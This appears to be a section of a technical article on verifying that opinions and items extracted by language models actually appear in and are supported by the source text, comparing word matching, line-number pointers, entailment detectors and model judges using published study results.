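1. The program searches for all the items together as exact runs of words, ignoring capitals. It keeps them in the model's order, so the second "Ahab" in the output goes to the second "Ahab" in the text.
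2. It searches for each remaining item separately, again as an exact run.
3. If an item is still missing, it looks for the longest opening part of the item that does appear in the source. The item gets the position of that part and the status "lesser".
4. If no opening part appears, it allows gaps and small differences in word endings. It accepts a passage that contains at least 75% of the item's words in the same order, provided that these words make up at least a third of the passage.
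5. Anything left gets no position.

In the laptop output, "incredibly fast" and "and the price feels a bit high" match exactly. "Good quality for price" fails every step because the review doesn't contain "good", and at most two of the four words, "for" and "price", can match. The program would remove this invented record and keep the other two.

The looser steps would also accept other invented text. If the model had written "price is a bargain", step 3 would match the word "price" and give the record a position. The README's one-line filter would then keep the invented praise, because it keeps every item that has a position. "Not a bit high" would also pass, because three of its four words, exactly 75%, are in the review. Developers who need exact quotations should check the status as well as the position, or switch off step 3 and raise the threshold.

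LangExtract also doesn't align the *attributes* that a model attaches to an item with the source text, and HexDocs describes these attributes as "untrusted". In the README's sample, the exemplar is a line from *Romeo and Juliet* in which Romeo has the emotional state "wonder", while the new text mentions him only as the man Juliet's heart aches for. If a model copied both the name and the attribute from the exemplar, the program would find "Romeo" in the new text and keep "wonder" with it. In a review system, sentiment would normally be such an attribute.

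### How close should a match be?

Neither the README nor Google's launch post gives an error rate for the matching. Other researchers have used similar searches. *SEER* (2025) tests whether models can pick out the phrases in a text that express an emotion. It ignores punctuation and capitals, then requires an exact match. In one basic task, 12.3% of the phrases from LLaMA 3.2-3B, the model behind the laptop output, were not in the text. The rate was 15.2% for LLaMA 3.1-8B and 16.3% for Microsoft's Phi4-mini.

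Chain-of-thought prompting had minimal impact on these rates. This is a rare direct measurement of how reasoning affects invented wording, and it supports neither the large benefit in Nie and Sun's case study nor the harm that their similarity scores suggested. However, the measure is strict and counts a phrase with one changed word the same as a complete invention. Rates were at most 5% for the models tested with another type of prompt, "Highlight", so the form of the request seems to have mattered more than the reasoning.

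A strict match can also reject good items. For *PaliBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini extracted corresponding passages from English translations of Buddhist texts. About 95% of the passages matched the source word for word or after minor changes to details such as quotation marks and spaces. Most of the rest were also legitimate, including some that filled in text the translator had shortened with an ellipsis. Only 0.2% remained suspicious, so exact matching alone would have discarded nearly 5% of the passages for almost no benefit.

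The result of a check also depends on the condition of the source text. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract subject-relation-object triples and quote the evidence for each. At a threshold of 80% similarity, 7.74% of the quotations had no match in the parsed papers. Excluding evidence from tables and figures reduced this to 1.44%, so some of the failures may come from converting tables and figures into plain text rather than from the model.

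A lower similarity threshold accepts more fair rewordings but also more invented items. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) checked the titles of cited papers with a similarity threshold of 80%. In a manual audit of 115 citations, 21% were hallucinated citations that had passed the check, so the researchers raised the threshold to 90%. A threshold is harder to choose for short opinions, because changing one word in a four-word opinion leaves 75% of the words in place, whether the new word is a synonym or an opposite.

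Comparing embeddings doesn't reliably show that an extracted item is in the source, because a statement that reverses the source's meaning can still get a high score, as with OFR. *Beyond GDPR* (2026) reports that 98.32% of the passages a model extracted from privacy policies matched their source at a threshold of 0.95, but its check relied on embeddings whenever the exact search failed.

Near matches are safer to use when only the source's wording is kept. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) extracts the established facts from criminal-court opinions. After each extraction, a program finds the corresponding passage and stores it in place of the model's text. In the laptop review, this would change "not a bit high" back to "a bit high", but it would not correct a wrong sentiment score.

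### Returning line numbers instead of words

A system can also prevent invented wording by not letting the model write the opinion at all. The model returns a *pointer*, such as a line number, and a program copies the text from that line:

```
1  Incredibly fast and lightweight.
2  Battery life too short,
3  price a bit high.

Records: [performance, line 1, 1], [portability, line 1, 1],
         [battery life, line 2, -1], [price, line 3, -1]
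```

"Good quality for price" can't appear in these records because no line contains it. The model could still return [price, line 3, 1], which labels the complaint as praise. Pointers are also coarser than quotations. Line 1 contains two opinions, so both of its records would contain the whole line.

The type of pointer affects accuracy. In their *GPT-NER* experiments, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 for each name and its position in the sentence. F1 was 38.7, compared with 92.7 when the model repeated the sentence and marked the names. GPT-3 often confused the number of characters with the number of words. Newer models may count better, but they don't need to count if the lines of the source are numbered.

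Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested line numbers on hospital guidelines. The model had to answer clinicians' questions, such as which blood tests a patient with a kidney injury needs, either by copying text or by listing line numbers. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B on 96 questions, with precision and recall measured by the words shared with a reference answer:

| Output | Average length | Precision | Recall | F1 |
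|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 45 words | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Line numbers | 109 words | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

In the study by Ive and colleagues, line numbers had better recall than copying but worse precision and F1, although the researchers conclude that line numbers outperformed copying. The gain in recall may come from the instructions. In the published prompts, the researchers asked the model for the maximum number of relevant lines when it gave line numbers, but told it to prefer the minimum when it copied text. The reference answers also consisted of lines selected from the guidelines, which could favor output in whole lines.

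Three clinicians found no major omissions in the line-number answers and minor omissions in 8.3% of them, but 29% contained unnecessary additions. When a different prompt asked for the smallest safe set of copied sentences, 16.7% of answers had major omissions. In this study, the loss of completeness therefore occurred with the request for a minimal answer, not with the use of line numbers. Line numbers reduced precision, especially in long documents. On national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini's line-number answers came to 441 words each with a precision of 0.15, compared with 69 words and 0.59 for copying.

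The study doesn't count invented sentences in the copied answers, so it can't show how much invention the line numbers prevented. Finding the exact place is difficult in long business documents. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang and colleagues counted an item as grounded only if both its value and its location were correct. The best system's F1 was 84.9% when it only had to give the right page, but 46.4% when it had to give the exact words. Finding the place should be much easier in a review of a few sentences.

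### The right words in the wrong record

Word searches and pointers both establish where the words came from. They don't establish that the record is correct, as these invented records for the laptop review show:

| Record | Exact word search | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| [price, "a bit high", −1] | passes | yes |
| [price, "a bit high", 1] | passes | no, wrong sentiment |
| [battery life, "incredibly fast", 1] | passes | no, wrong aspect |
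| [portability, "easy to carry", 1] | fails | yes, if "lightweight" allows it |

In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted 264 legal references from 50 court judgments, and 31 of them were false. Twelve of the 31 were phrases that appeared in the judgment but weren't legal principles, so a word search would have accepted them. Another eight were real legal principles but ungrounded, because the judgment never cited them. The project's filter removed 29 of the 31 false references and 7 (3%) of the 233 valid ones.

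Checking the words around an extracted item can help confirm it. For invoices, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes searching for each amount near its expected label, such as "Total:", and giving a lower score to an amount found elsewhere in the document. A program that extracts opinions from product reviews could similarly check whether "battery" is in the same clause as the opinion filed under battery life.

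Requiring an aspect word near the opinion would reject valid records whenever the reviewer only implied the aspect, as in "Incredibly fast" with no aspect word nearby. If the list of aspects is fixed, it is better to search the review for the opinion and check that the aspect label is on the list. These checks can't show whether the opinion is about that aspect, because that depends on what the review means.

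### Asking whether the review supports the record

An *entailment* check tests whether one text supports another. A program turns the record into a sentence, such as "The reviewer thinks the laptop is good value for its price." A detector then checks whether the review supports that sentence. A good detector should reject this one, since the reviewer finds the price a bit high for the features. It should accept a sentence saying that the laptop is fast, and it could also flag the neutral score for the price if the program included that score in the sentence.

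In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a detector from Llama 3.1-8B that explains each verdict. They tested it on 12 datasets, including summaries, dialogues and answers based on retrieved documents, and measured *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B before training | 56.3 | not reported |
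| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |

FaithLens matched GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the cost. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this result no longer shows that FaithLens matches the best model available. Its scores ranged from 79.0 to 92.4 across datasets, none of which consisted of extracted triples. Accuracy on triples could depend on how well the program turns them into sentences.

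An accuracy like this is too low for automatic deletion. Suppose a model returns 1,000 records, of which 15 are ungrounded, close to the rate of made-up terms for GPT-3.5. A detector that judges 86% of each kind correctly would flag 13 of the 15, but also 138 good records. Only about one in twelve flagged records would be ungrounded, and deleting them all would remove 14% of the good records. The detector is more useful after a word search has found the records most likely to be wrong.

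An entailment check accepts valid items that a strict search rejects, such as a complaint about battery life that the customer only implied by mentioning frequent charging. This flexibility means it may also accept an inference that the source doesn't quite support.

### Using a language model as the judge

A general language model can also do this check if a developer gives it the review, the record and a question about them. This is the loosest check, because the standard depends on how the model interprets the question. It can still work well. In the clinical study of 95 models, a medical expert agreed that nearly all of the items the judge model had flagged were hallucinations.

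In *self-verification*, the model that extracted the items also judges them. After GPT-3 had extracted names from news sentences, Wang and colleagues asked it questions such as whether "Hendrix" in the sentence was a location, giving it examples of correct yes and no answers. Precision rose from 88.5 to 89.8 and F1 from 90.0 to 90.9. Recall also rose, from 91.4 to 92.1, even though a filter that only removes names can't find new ones. Something else must have changed between the two runs, so the check may not account for the whole gain.

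The question also assumes that the name is in the sentence. For the laptop review, the equivalent question would be "Is 'Good quality for price' in the review an opinion about the price?" The phrase is plainly an opinion about price, so a judge model could answer yes even though the reviewer never wrote it. A better prompt would ask the model to quote the supporting words first, so that a program could search the review for them.

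Small models can be poor judges. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, gave 14 models factual passages, half of which contained altered facts. Counting "uncertain" as half a point, accuracy in English was 84.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.3% for GPT-5.4 and 54.8% for Llama 3.1-8B, which is barely above guessing. The models had to rely on memory, so checking against a review should be easier. But the best English score was only 72.4% when the same study used logs of AI agents' actions, which contained the relevant evidence but were much longer and more complicated than a review.

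Thinking mode helped the Qwen3 models in the study find and correct altered facts. Reasoning may therefore help the judge more than the extracting model, though none of this research compared the two directly.

### How reasoning can hide the warning signs

Some detectors use only signals from the model that wrote the answer, such as the probability of its words or its stated confidence, and don't use the source. These signals were unreliable in extraction from court documents. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) found no confidence threshold that separated correct items from incorrect ones, and the model's confidence was sometimes very high for a wrong answer.

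Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that written reasoning often makes such signals less useful. They tested eight hallucination detectors with four models on trivia questions and news summaries. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than chance.

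AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. That is only moderately more than half, but the effect differed between detectors. These totals for five of them come from adding up the published counts:

| Signal | Comparisons weakened by reasoning, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The model's judgment of its own answer | 68 |
| Probability of the words | 64 |
| Contradictions between repeated answers | 56 |
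| Consistency of internal states across repeated answers | 48 |
| Attention patterns | 41 |

For example, when asked about Walter Matthau's first film, a model that reasoned in steps referred to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its answer was still wrong, but its stated certainty could rise from 0.2 to 1.0. Detectors that compare repeated answers were less affected, because a made-up answer may change when the question is repeated.

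Reasoning also corrected many answers, which may explain part of the decline, since the remaining errors may have already been the hardest to detect. On multiple-choice science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B from 90.5% to 97.7%, while AUROC fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. For news summaries, the task closest to extraction, reasoning weakened the detectors in 109 of the 168 comparisons the paper lists.

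Searching the review avoids this problem, because the result for a record doesn't depend on how the model produced it. An entailment detector or a judge should likewise receive only the review and the record, because a plausible justification in the extracting model's reasoning could influence the verdict.

### A workable order of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks and delete as little as possible at each stage. After repairing the exemplars, a developer could proceed as follows:

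| Check | What to do if a record fails | Cost in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label on the list? | Ask for another label | None if the model finds one; deletion would lose faithful opinions |
| Are the opinion's words in the review, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing? | Try a close match | None at this stage; deletion would have cost *PaliBench* nearly 5% |
| Is there a close match, at 85% to 90% similarity? | Extract that opinion again, then delete it if it still fails | Paraphrases that the second attempt doesn't turn into quotations |
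| Does the review support the whole record? | Ask a stronger model or a person | None if the reviewer is right; 14% with automatic deletion in the example above |
| Does each opinion in the review have a record? | Extract the missing ones | None; this check recovers lost records |

If the program finds a close match in the review, it should store the review's wording instead of the model's. If it finds none, searching the few-shot examples for the same phrase can show whether one of them needs rewriting.

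The similarity threshold is the setting that most needs testing on real data. A developer could label a few hundred records by hand, try several thresholds, and count both the invented opinions that pass and the good ones that fail. Systems that allow paraphrases or standard names should send items that fail the match to the entailment check instead of deleting them. In Qian's test on security reports, deleting them would have removed most of the output.

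The last check in the table finds omissions, which the others can't detect. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses a version of it when extracting rules from documents. The system first marks the passages that should lead to a rule. It then discards rules whose quotations have no match above 0.85. If no remaining rule's quotation overlaps at least half of a marked passage, the system extracts from that passage again. In the laptop review, this would send "lightweight" and the complaint about the battery back to the model, provided that it had first marked them as opinions.
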